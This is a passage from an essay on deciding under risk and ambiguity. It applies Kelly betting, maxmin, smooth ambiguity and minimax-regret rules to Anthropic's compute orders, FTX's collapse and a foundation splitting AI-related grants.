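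The best stake in the 60% bet depends heavily on the bettor's preferences. Someone who values wealth at its square root should stake 38% in every round, even though their wealth would then typically grow by only 0.1% a round. Someone for whom losing half their wealth is twice as bad as doubling it is good should stake 10%. Neither should move towards the Kelly stake of 20% as the number of rounds increases, because, as the economist Jan Mossin showed, people with preferences of this kind can treat each round as if it were the last.

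Future opportunities can still change what money is worth now. In the essay's example, a traveller needs $5 for the bus and has no other use for money. If someone at the stop offers a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin, $2.50 becomes worth half a bus ride. Similarly, a laboratory that needs a minimum sum for its next experiment may reasonably take a bet that lowers the expected logarithm of its wealth.

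Samuelson's objection seems right as a matter of logic. The Kelly rule is justified only if there is a reason to value resources roughly logarithmically, and repeating the bets isn't such a reason. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* still recommends the rule as a rule of thumb, because people's wellbeing seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of their money. An organisation needs a different reason, such as that going broke would stop it from funding good projects.

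### Buying computing power at Anthropic

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei gave his reasons for limiting Anthropic's orders for computing power. He said an order of $1 trillion a year for five years, $5 trillion in all, could bankrupt the company.

| Revenue growth from $10 billion a year | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
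|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | none |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

With this order, Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue grew only fivefold a year, a rate that would be a great success for almost any other company. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" that could prevent the bankruptcy. Anthropic could use the spare computing power to train better models, but that research wouldn't bring in money in time to pay this year's bill.

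Patel found this caution hard to square with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei gave about even odds that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and 90% odds within ten. He replied that the order was a bet on when customers would start paying. Even after such AI exists, he said, trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to arrive, and perhaps as many as five. Companies have to get new software through legal and security reviews, and a new drug still needs factories and regulatory approval. An organisation can therefore be confident about how AI will develop but too unsure of when the revenue will arrive to bet heavily on a particular date.

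The Kelly rule also favours holding something back. Under it, a bettor with a 90% chance of winning a double-or-nothing bet stakes only 80% of their money. Amodei chose an order that could support revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions. He accepted that it "won't capture the full 10x a year", so if demand kept growing at that pace, Anthropic would have to leave some of it to others.

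Patel's main objection was about competitors. Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of computing power a year would achieve much more than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

That reply is less convincing when there are several competitors. Suppose five rivals each stake everything, three times, on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling their money. Each has a 22% chance of surviving with eight times its original money, while a Kelly bettor who wins all three rounds has only 1.7 times. If the rivals' luck is independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them survives and is far ahead. If they are all betting on the same demand for AI, they win or fail together, and the chance is only 22%. A company that thinks the first laboratory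 to reach some threshold will win everything could rationally take more risk than a Kelly bettor would.

Some rivals could also survive a losing bet. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital investment in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). All three have large profits from other businesses, so an order that would put all of Anthropic at risk would endanger a smaller share of what they have. Amodei's warning about bankruptcy applies best to competitors that also depend mainly on selling AI.

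### What Anthropic has bought since

Anthropic's revenue has stayed close to the curve that Amodei said he couldn't rely on. It was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo. That is $68 billion at an annual rate. Another quarter of growth at the same pace would bring the annual rate to about $100 billion, the figure that tenfold growth implied for the end of the year.

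The company's orders have grown too. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported planned spending of at least $518 billion with six partners. Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of this or would have to pay for it whether or not it used the capacity. The $900.9 billion total in November covers more suppliers and runs to 2045, but is still less than a single year of the order that Amodei had called ruinous. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) gives the planned capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, up from 1.4 in 2025. This growth is fast, but far below tenfold a year.

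The total overstates how much Anthropic has staked. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it depended on contractual conditions or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The most flexible large deal is with Elon Musk's companies. KSL reported in September that Anthropic could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the deal's value at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

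The payments due in the next year are a better measure of the danger. EconoTimes reports that they total $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its third-quarter level, these payments alone would slightly exceed its revenue for the year. Customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June, according to Kahn. But the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover the year's payments even if revenue fell sharply.

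A company can make the same bet smaller relative to its resources by selling shares, because the new shareholders take on part of the loss. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's case, that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading laboratories. But a company can't count on selling shares in a bad year, because investors may pull back from the whole industry just when the company's revenue disappoints.

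Anthropic's caution has also had drawbacks. One is the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing power in its third-quarter accounts. Customers also seem to have noticed the shortage. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these limits come with the plans customers chose, so the survey doesn't measure the shortage exactly, but the gap is what one would expect if Anthropic had ordered too little computing power.

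None of this proves that Anthropic should have ordered more. The policy is meant to help the company survive a bad year, which hasn't come yet, and people who overbet also look wise until their first loss. The policy may not even be cautious enough. Amodei has described planning for a 10th-percentile outcome. If any worse outcome meant bankruptcy, and Anthropic took the same independent risk each year, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years. Its ability to raise money and cancel some contracts should improve those odds, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

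### FTX and the opposite policy

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, openly rejected the Kelly rule. In December 2020 he discussed a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake, offered to someone with $100,000. Under the Kelly rule, the stake would be about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because the value he placed on money rose almost in proportion to the amount. He planned to give his fortune away, and thought a very large amount could be spent on the world's problems before more money stopped being useful.

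In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a repeated double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided that the new Earths really existed and didn't affect one another, and that the number of rounds was finite. After ten rounds there would be one chance in 840 of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise there would be none. The expected number is 1.2, more than the one Earth at the start, so a risk-neutral player should accept. Under the Kelly criterion, a player would stake 2% of their wealth on a bet with those odds.

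Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, and Alameda's lenders asked for their money back. Alameda repaid them with money that belonged to FTX's customers. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits that November, FTX was about $8 billion short, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

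Fraud explains most of what happened to the customers. An exchange that keeps its customers' deposits separate can return them all, whatever its owner thinks about risk. Without the customers' deposits, Alameda would probably have failed in the summer of 2022, and the losses would have fallen on its owners and lenders. The size of Alameda's bets helps explain why it needed rescuing. By using other people's deposits, it was in effect betting more than it owned.

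Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may also help explain the fraud, but the case is better evidence about honesty than about bet sizing. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he didn't think rules such as "don't steal" fitted into his utilitarian ethics. Someone who treats theft as a gamble will compare the gain with the chance of getting caught, and the judge said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried had made a very bad bet about that chance. But many people are risk-neutral about charity and don't steal, and someone who sizes bets by the Kelly criterion could still steal.

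FTX's collapse shows how a ruined organisation can miss later gains from a winning bet. Bankman-Fried's companies put $500 million into Anthropic. The administrators who wound up FTX had to raise cash, so they sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic was valued at nearly $1.5 trillion at its flotation, by Patience's figures. Even after Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors, the stake would have been worth many times the sale price.

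### When a grant-maker can be ruined

A failed grant seldom threatens the foundation that made it, and some people think philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. A foundation that spends $5 million on a project is $5 million poorer whether or not the project succeeds. Grants usually earn no money back, so they don't compound like Kelly's bets.

An exception is an organisation whose future income depends on its results. If a charity's donors give 20% more after a good year and 20% less after a bad one, its budget compounds like the bettor's money, and a long run of bad years could close it. A bad year is much less dangerous for a foundation funded by a single loyal billionaire.

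The endowment that pays for the grants is different, because its investments compound. Many argue that charitable investors should take far more risk than people saving for retirement. On this view, small donors hardly run into diminishing returns, so they should choose the investment with the highest expected return, and perhaps borrow to buy more of it.

The argument leaves out what the other donors own. Suppose a hundred foundations each provide 1% of the money for a cause, and all hold the same technology shares. If the shares double, every foundation has twice as much to give, and the extra money goes to projects that none of them had thought worth funding. If the shares crash, excellent projects go without. Because their money rises and falls together, each foundation should invest about as cautiously as a single owner of the whole sum would. A foundation can take a much larger risk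 on something the others don't own, such as its founder's start-up, because the cause loses at most 1% of its funding if the start-up fails.

Effective altruism, the movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, had two major sources of funding shrink in 2022. FTX collapsed, and shares in Meta and Asana, the main source of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lost most of their value. A donor who had kept their money in safe bonds could have paid for good projects that other funders had to drop. Start-ups also tend to do badly when the stock market does, so a founder's losses are more likely to come when other donors are losing money too.

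The donors as a group should be more cautious the faster returns to their cause diminish. Economists often describe this rate with a number that is 0 if value is proportional to money and 1 if value grows with the logarithm of money. In 2021, Alexander Berger and Peter Favaloro of Open Philanthropy estimated it at about 0.375 for the kind of charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable investing, had put it at 1 or more, and possibly above 3. On the 60% double-or-nothing bet, the donors should together stake 49% of their money if the number is 0.375, 20% if it is 1, and 7% if it is 3.

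Much of this gap comes from measuring different things. The lower estimate measures how quickly a funder's returns fall if it spends more while everyone else's circumstances stay the same. But in a boom other funders are richer too, and so are some of the people they want to help, which makes an extra dollar less useful. Defenders of the lower figure reply that foreign aid, the budgets of poor countries and subsistence farming don't follow share prices closely from year to year. They add that a funder with many causes can turn to the next one when returns in the first fall. The first reply is weaker for AI safety, where much of the money comes from people who own shares in technology companies.

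For work that prevents catastrophes, returns could diminish quickly or hardly at all. Suppose a disaster happens only if every safeguard against it fails. If each safeguard fails half the time, the first cuts the risk from 100% to 50%, but the tenth cuts it by about 0.1 percentage points. If each safeguard fails 99% of the time, the tenth reduces the risk by about nine tenths as much as the first. Donors who expect returns to diminish quickly should protect a minimum budget for the cause, while those who expect them to hardly diminish can be close to risk-neutral.

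A funder's losses can also ruin organisations that didn't choose to take the risk. The staff of FTX's Future Fund, a large supporter of AI safety work, resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other work because of those promises. A foundation that pays most of another organisation's budget should therefore hold enough in safe assets to cover the grants it has promised, however much risk it takes with the rest.

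## Guard against the least favourable credible probabilities

Expected value and the Kelly rule both require a single probability, such as the foundation's working figure of 0.4. Rules based on *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, use the whole range of credible probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urns

The classic example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player knows nothing about the mix in the other. The player wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mix.

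No single probability can explain these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think that fewer than half the balls in the other urn are black. But they also prefer the known urn when betting on red, which would mean that fewer than half are red, and both can't be true. Yet Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". On his account, people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst.

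*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) offered a simple rule that fits these choices. The rule, *maxmin expected utility*, scores each option by its expected value under the credible probability that is worst for it, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest score. The unknown urn might contain no black balls, so a bet on black there scores $0, while the same bet on the known urn scores $50.

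Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they followed this rule. One condition is that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a bet on black and a bet on red from the unknown urn each score $0, but half a stake on each guarantees $50. A second condition is that mixing both options with the same certain amount doesn't change which one is better. Standard expected utility theory requires this for a mixture with any third option, even one that hedges only one of the two. Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped that broader requirement because hedging can change which option someone prefers.

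### The foundation hedges completely

The foundation can give a share *x* to Programme A, which pays off only if AI transforms the world early, and the rest to Programme B. Its expected payoff is 48 − 28*x* if the probability of early transformation is 0.2, the lowest credible value, and 24 + 36*x* if it is 0.6, the highest. For any given split, the expected payoff changes linearly with this probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the range.

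| Share to A | Expected payoff at 0.2 | Expected payoff at 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 41 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.375 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 42 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 27 | 51 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Maxmin puts $37.5 million into A and $62.5 million into B. The foundation then receives 37.5 units whether the transformation is early or late, so its payoff doesn't depend on the disputed probability. If the true probability is 0.4, this split lowers the expected payoff by only 2.5 units compared with backing A alone. At 0.6, it lowers it by 22.5 units. A foundation that would find such a loss hard to accept might prefer a different rule, which minimises its largest regret.

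The 37.5% is close to the Kelly rule's 40% only by coincidence. Kelly's share equals the probability, whatever the payoffs, whereas maxmin sets the share that makes the two payoffs equal. Oddly, if A's full payoff doubled to 200 units, maxmin would cut A's share to 23%, because less money would then be enough to match B's payoff. If A's payoff rose above 240, A would be the better programme at every credible probability, and maxmin would give it all the money.

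The split that the rule recommends also depends little on how much people disagree. The two programmes are equally good at a probability of 0.375, and any range with values on both sides of that figure produces the same split. A foundation whose experts' estimates all fall between 0.37 and 0.38 would hedge as fully as one whose experts' estimates range from 0 to 1.

### A less extreme version

A foundation can dislike ambiguity without planning only for the worst case. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule with two rounds of averaging. The decision maker calculates an option's expected value under each credible probability. They then transform these values with a function that gives extra weight to the low ones, and average the results according to how plausible each probability seems. The plausibility weights express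 the decision maker's beliefs and the function expresses their caution, whereas maxmin uses one set of probabilities to capture both.

Suppose the foundation uses a logarithm and gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.6. It then maximises

½ ln(48 − 28*x*) + ½ ln(24 + 36*x*).

The best share for A is about 52%, which gives an expected 33.3 units at a probability of 0.2 and 42.9 at 0.6. The smooth rule applies the logarithm to expected values, whereas Kelly's rule applies it to the payoff the foundation actually receives. If the probability were known, a foundation following the smooth rule would choose the option with the highest expected value.

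A's share depends on how cautious the foundation is and on the weights it uses. With a square root in place of the logarithm, A's share is 67%. The share falls towards the maxmin figure of 37.5% as the function bends more sharply, and the whole $100 million goes to A if the function is close enough to a straight line. With the logarithm, A's share rises from 0% to 100% as the weight on 0.6 increases from 28% to 70%.

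It is hard to say where those weights should come from. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a special case of the smooth rule in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probability. That belief makes sense for an urn, because someone can keep drawing balls and putting them back. But AI will transform the world at most once, and afterwards nobody will be able to tell whether 0.2 or 0.6 was the better estimate. The foundation therefore has to choose its weights by judgement, and if it trusts them, a critic can ask why it doesn't average the two probabilities and use 0.4.

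### Ambiguity aversion can favour concentration

So far ambiguity aversion has led the foundation to split its money, but that depends on which programmes are available. Suppose a third, Programme C, would yield 38 units with full funding however soon the transformation comes, perhaps because it trains officials in skills they will need in either case. No mix of A and B can guarantee more than 37.5 units, so maxmin puts the whole $100 million into C. The expected-value rule, with a probability of 0.4, also concentrates the money, but still in A. The smooth rule with a logarithm gives 81% to C, 19% to A and nothing to B.

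Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, identifies when an ambiguity-averse donor should split their money. A donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's method works and 1 if it doesn't. The chance that the first method works is either 25% or 75%. If the two charities rely on opposing scientific theories, the second method's chance may be 75% when the first's is 25%, and 25% when the first's is 75%. Giving everything to one charity then has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5 units. An even split has an expected value of 3 units in both cases, so it removes the ambiguity.

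Splitting does not improve the worst case when the two probabilities are unrelated. Suppose one project has a 30% to 50% chance of success, a project in a different field has a 25% to 55% chance, and each would yield 100 units if it succeeded. Both chances could be at the bottom of their ranges at once. The first project would then have an expected yield of 30 units, the second 25, and any split something in between, so an organisation following maxmin should put everything into the first. Programmes A and B are unusual because whatever makes A less likely to pay off makes B more likely to.

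Buchak also stresses that the answer depends on what the world is like without the donation. The 37.5% split protects the foundation's own contribution. Suppose instead that the foundation applies maxmin to the state of the whole world, and that without its money the world would be worth 500 units if the transformation is early and 1,000 if it is late, the figures used earlier for risk aversion. An early transformation is then the worse outcome however the foundation divides its money, so the least favourable probability is always 0.6. The foundation should put everything into A, which is by far the better programme at that probability.

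Even when it considers only its own contribution, the foundation has to be fairly averse to ambiguity before it hedges. Buchak mostly uses a rule that takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst expected values, and counts anyone who gives the best value less than half the weight as ambiguity-averse. If the foundation gives the best value a weight of up to about 44%, it splits its money exactly as it would under maxmin. Between about 44% and 50%, it still counts as ambiguity-averse but puts everything into A.

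### Equal shares or a single option

Results from finance show how much depends on what exactly is unknown. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, consider an investor who has a best guess about how several assets will behave but doesn't fully trust it. The investor prepares for the worst distribution of returns within a certain distance of the best guess, and the distance represents how far wrong the guess might be. For many common measures of risk, they prove that

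worst-case risk = risk under the best guess + constant × distance × concentration.

In the simplest version, concentration is the largest share in the portfolio, which is 1 for a single asset and 1/7 for an equal split among seven. If the investor trusts the best guess, the first term determines the portfolio. As trust falls, the last term increasingly determines it, and equal shares make that term as small as possible.

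The investor doesn't need to be very distrustful for an equal split to be best. Pflug and colleagues tested the result on 151 weeks of returns for seven assets, including American shares, gold and property. With one standard measure of risk, an equal split became the best choice once the investor allowed for errors totalling 2.6 percentage points a week across the seven assets. The theorem guaranteed this only at 7.3 points.

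They don't recommend an equal split as a general policy. The split comes out equal because their measure of distance treats a given error as just as plausible in one asset as in any other. They also say the proof doesn't cover another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler distance. An equal split also depends on how someone lists the options. In experiments by the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, people put more of their money into shares when a pension plan offered more share funds. A foundation that listed three programmes for an early transformation and one for a late transformation, then split its money equally, would put 75% on the early one without discussing its probability.

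The opposite advice follows if the investor knows how each asset behaves on its own but not how the assets move together. Suppose two options have the same expected return, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 15. (The standard deviation measures how widely results vary around their average.)

| Portfolio | Standard deviation if uncorrelated | Standard deviation if they move together |
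|---|---|---|
| First option only | 10 | 10 |
| 69% first, 31% second | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Second option only | 15 | 15 |

The mix in the middle row is the safest possible if the options are uncorrelated. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of any mix is the weighted average of 10 and 15, so no mix can be safer than the first option alone. An investor who doesn't know how the two are correlated, and who prepares for the worst case, should put everything into the first. This doesn't matter to a risk-neutral organisation with proportional payoffs, because correlation doesn't affect the expected value of a mix.

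Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, prove that complete uncertainty about how assets' returns depend on each other leads to holding a single asset under a family of risk measures. The family includes expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty*, extend the result to measures outside the family, including those based on a single percentile of the losses. Amodei uses a measure of that kind in his policy of planning Anthropic's orders for a 10th-percentile outcome.

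When risk is measured by a percentile, the worst case needn't be the one in which projects succeed or fail together. Suppose two projects each have a 4% chance of failing completely, and an organisation wants to be 95% sure of losing nothing. Either project alone meets that standard. If the organisation splits its money equally and the two never fail at the same time, it fails the standard because it has an 8% chance of losing half. Many people would still prefer the split, since in that case it can't lose everything. This seems a good reason not to judge risk by a single percentile.

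The result doesn't always hold. When risk is measured by standard deviation, Liu and Liu's proof that a single asset is best requires all the returns to have distributions of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. In one example, two assets have equal standard deviations, but one has a normal distribution and the other has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Even when their returns move together as closely as they can, they don't match perfectly, so mixing the assets reduces risk a little. In another example with three assets, a moderately risk-averse investor who knows that the assets are independent puts 33% into the first and 67% into the second. The same investor, knowing nothing about how the assets are related, would put everything into the second. A somewhat more risk-averse investor who knows equally little would mix the second and third.

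Partial knowledge of the correlation can be enough to justify some diversification. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 15, adding some of the second option reduces risk as long as the correlation is below two thirds. An investor who could rule out any correlation above 0.3 would put about 23% into the second option and face a standard deviation of at most 9.3. Liu and Liu suggest blending a best guess about dependence with the worst case, weighted by the investor's confidence in the guess. Applying this to AI organisations requires evidence about how closely their bets move together in practice.

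Pflug and Pohl attribute the contrast between the two theorems to what each strategy requires an investor to know. An investor can divide money equally without knowing anything about the assets, but has to know which asset is best to concentrate well. Most AI organisations seldom have good estimates of how any one project will do, so the argument for a single option doesn't suit them well. The table above is more useful to them as a warning that spreading money on the assumption that projects are independent may be riskier than backing only the safest one.

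### What Buchak concludes about giving

Buchak also asks whether donors should prefer programmes that will almost certainly do a little good, or ones that slightly change the chance of something enormous. In Buchak's simplified world, a very bad event is worth −100, a very good one 100, and anything else 0. A "steady increase" programme adds about 1 unit if neither event happens. "Existential insurance", such as campaigning against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions, lowers the probability of the bad event by one percentage point. An "existential lottery", such as settling Mars, raises the probability of the good event by the same amount. Each programme adds 1 unit of expected value.

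Risk-averse donors give more weight to worse outcomes, so they prefer the insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the lottery. Risk-seeking donors rank the three in the opposite order. The steady programme is sure to help, but it never ranks first, whatever the donors' attitude to risk.

Ambiguity aversion can put the steady programme first. Suppose the insurance and the lottery could each change the probability by anything from zero to two percentage points. A donor following maxmin values both at zero, while the steady programme is still worth 1 unit. If the donor instead gives the best case a quarter of the weight and the worst case the rest, the two uncertain programmes are worth half a unit each. For someone who dislikes both risk and ambiguity, the choice between insurance and the steady programme depends on which aversion is stronger.

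Much AI safety work resembles the insurance, and its effect is hard to estimate. A very cautious funder can therefore have reasons both for and against supporting it. Risk aversion favours the work because it makes the worst outcomes less likely, but ambiguity aversion counts against it because nobody can say how much less likely. The comparison also assumes that the programmes have equal expected value, and a large enough difference would outweigh both attitudes.

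Buchak doesn't settle whether donors should use their own attitudes to risk and ambiguity, those of the people they want to help, or a single attitude that is correct for everyone. What donors should do also depends on whether giving is something they do individually or jointly. If other donors already favour one charity heavily, an ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the total result should give everything to the other one, which hedges the donors as a group. Greaves and colleagues showed with their own urn example what can go wrong when each donor hedges separately. Buchak thinks many answers to these questions will lead to some aversion to risk or ambiguity, since many donors and recipients have such attitudes.

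### Broken plans and unwelcome information

Maxmin can lead an organisation to make a plan and then abandon it. Suppose a forecaster will tell the foundation "early" or "late" before it commits its money, and is right 55% of the time whether the transformation comes early or late. The best plan in advance is to put 73% into A if the forecaster says "early" and nothing into A if the forecaster says "late". The expected payoff is then 40.2 units in both cases, more than the 37.5 that the foundation can guarantee without the forecaster.

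But a forecaster this unreliable barely changes the credible range. The range is 0.23 to 0.65 after "early" and 0.17 to 0.55 after "late". Both ranges still include 0.375, so a foundation that applies maxmin again after hearing the forecast puts 37.5% into A whichever forecast it heard. It drops a plan that was better in both worlds, although nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

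The same foundation might refuse free information. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of an early transformation is 0.4, so the foundation puts everything into A and expects 40 units. A second forecaster offers an opinion, with a chance of being correct that could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. After either answer, the credible range becomes roughly 0.22 to 0.61. The foundation would then hedge and expect only 37.5 units, so it would give up as much as 2.5 units to avoid hearing the answer. It would also avoid the answer under the smooth rule with a logarithm if it thought a 30% and a 70% chance of being correct were equally likely, because it would move nearly half its money out of A after either answer.

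A director who averages the probabilities into a single figure and maximises expected value avoids both problems. A foundation that prefers maxmin can avoid them in both examples by writing down its plan before it consults anyone and then keeping to it, but by the time it acts, it may be following a plan that is no longer best under maxmin. It could instead enlarge the set of credible probabilities until its later choice looks best from the start, but in the first example this makes it consistent only by giving up the better plan. These objections are most serious for an organisation that revises its plans with every new forecast, as many AI organisations do.

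### Who decides what is credible?

Maxmin gives a lot of power to whoever sets the range. If the foundation's lowest credible estimate is 0.38, A is better throughout the range and gets the whole $100 million. If one more adviser says 0.37, A's share falls to 37.5%, even if twenty others say 0.6. The allocation under the expected-value rule can also change abruptly, but one adviser among twenty-one would hardly move the average.

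Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem works backwards from a person's choices to the set of probabilities that would explain them, so a foundation can't use it to decide what belongs in the range before making a choice. The smooth rule gives little weight to an estimate that few people believe, which limits a lone adviser's influence, but someone still has to assign the weights. A foundation that uses either rule should agree on who counts as credible before anyone calculates how that decision would affect the grants. Otherwise staff who favour one programme can argue for including or leaving out whichever estimate determines the result.

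## Limit regret or settle for good enough

Maxmin protects an organisation against a poor result but does not account for how much better another plan might have done. Decision theorists define *regret* as the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the world that came about. Under the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, an organisation picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

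### Two treatments, one of which works

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates the idea with an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone will catch it, and anyone who goes untreated will die. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but they don't know which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial.

If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole population either lives or dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half will survive. The largest possible regret from a single treatment is 100% of the population, because the other treatment might have saved everyone. An even split limits the regret to 50%, and any uneven split could lead to more, because the treatment that fewer people received may be the one that works.

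Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. At even odds, every split saves half the population on average, so a risk-neutral agency would be indifferent. The case for splitting gets stronger if some people will fall ill later, because the agency can learn from the early cases.

Maxmin also gives an even split here, because either treatment would save the same number of people if it worked. The two rules give different results when one option would do more good than the other if it worked.

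### The foundation leans towards Programme A

If AI transforms the world early, the foundation's best choice would have been to put everything into Programme A, which would have yielded 100 units. A foundation that gave A a share *x* has a regret of 100(1 − *x*). If the transformation is late, the best choice would have been to put everything into B, which would have yielded 60 units, and the regret is 60*x*.

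| Share to A | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.375 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.625 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The largest regret is smallest when the two regrets are equal, at *x* = 100/160. The foundation therefore puts $62.5 million into A and $37.5 million into B, the reverse of the maxmin split. Maxmin gives more to B because B achieves less with each dollar and so needs more money to match A's payoff. Minimax regret equalises the missed opportunities instead, which means giving more to A, where each missing dollar forfeits more. If A's full payoff doubled to 200 units, minimax regret would raise A's share to 77%, whereas maxmin would cut it. Most people would find the increase more sensible.

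This calculation ignores the forecasts. The foundation can include them by measuring regret in expected units at each credible probability of an early transformation. At a probability of 0.2, B is the best choice and the regret is 28*x*. At 0.6, A is the best choice and the regret is 36(1 − *x*). Giving A about 56% of the money minimises the largest regret, leaving the foundation at most 15.75 expected units short of the best choice, compared with up to 22.5 under the maxmin split.

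Measuring regret this way also gives a lone adviser less influence. Under maxmin, adding an estimate of 0.37 to a range of 0.38 to 0.6 took away most of A's money. Here it lowers A's share only from 100% to 98%, because at 0.37, backing A instead of B loses less than one unit.

### When the rule recommends a split

Manski derives a general formula for a planner who must choose between a status quo and an innovation. The planner knows that the status quo yields *W*. The innovation could yield anything from *L*, which is lower than *W*, to *U*, which is higher. If a share *x* of the population gets the innovation, the largest regret is (*U* − *W*)(1 − *x*) if the innovation turns out better and (*W* − *L*)*x* if it turns out worse. Setting these equal gives

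*x* = (*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*).

When either option might be better, this share is between 0 and 1, so the planner diversifies. In one of Manski's examples, a school district knows that its pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average. It could add a summer programme to prepare them, after which the average might be anywhere from 0 to 4 years. Under the formula, the district would assign (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the programme, whereas under maxmin it would assign none.

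The same formula applies to a foundation dividing its funding between Programme A and Programme C, the training scheme that yields 38 units regardless of when the transformation comes. Maxmin allocates all the funding to C, whereas minimax regret allocates 62% to A and the rest to C.

The formula applies only when each option's payoff is proportional to the share it receives. If each of the foundation's programmes needed $80 million to achieve anything, an even split could lead to 100 units of regret and funding A alone to only 60, so the foundation should concentrate on A. In *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, Manski (2009) shows that split allocations also minimise the largest regret in many problems where welfare isn't linear or where one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

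A planner must also be able to contain the consequences of each option. Manski gives climate policy as a case where this isn't possible. Governments can set different rules for different polluters, but everyone lives with the same climate. Rules for AI development could have a similar problem if a dangerous system built under one country's rules can harm people everywhere.

### What more data can do

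An organisation that gathers evidence presumably wants a decision rule that uses it. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. The policy's effect at home may differ from its effects abroad by an amount that depends on how different the countries are, so even perfect foreign data might not show whether it would help or harm.

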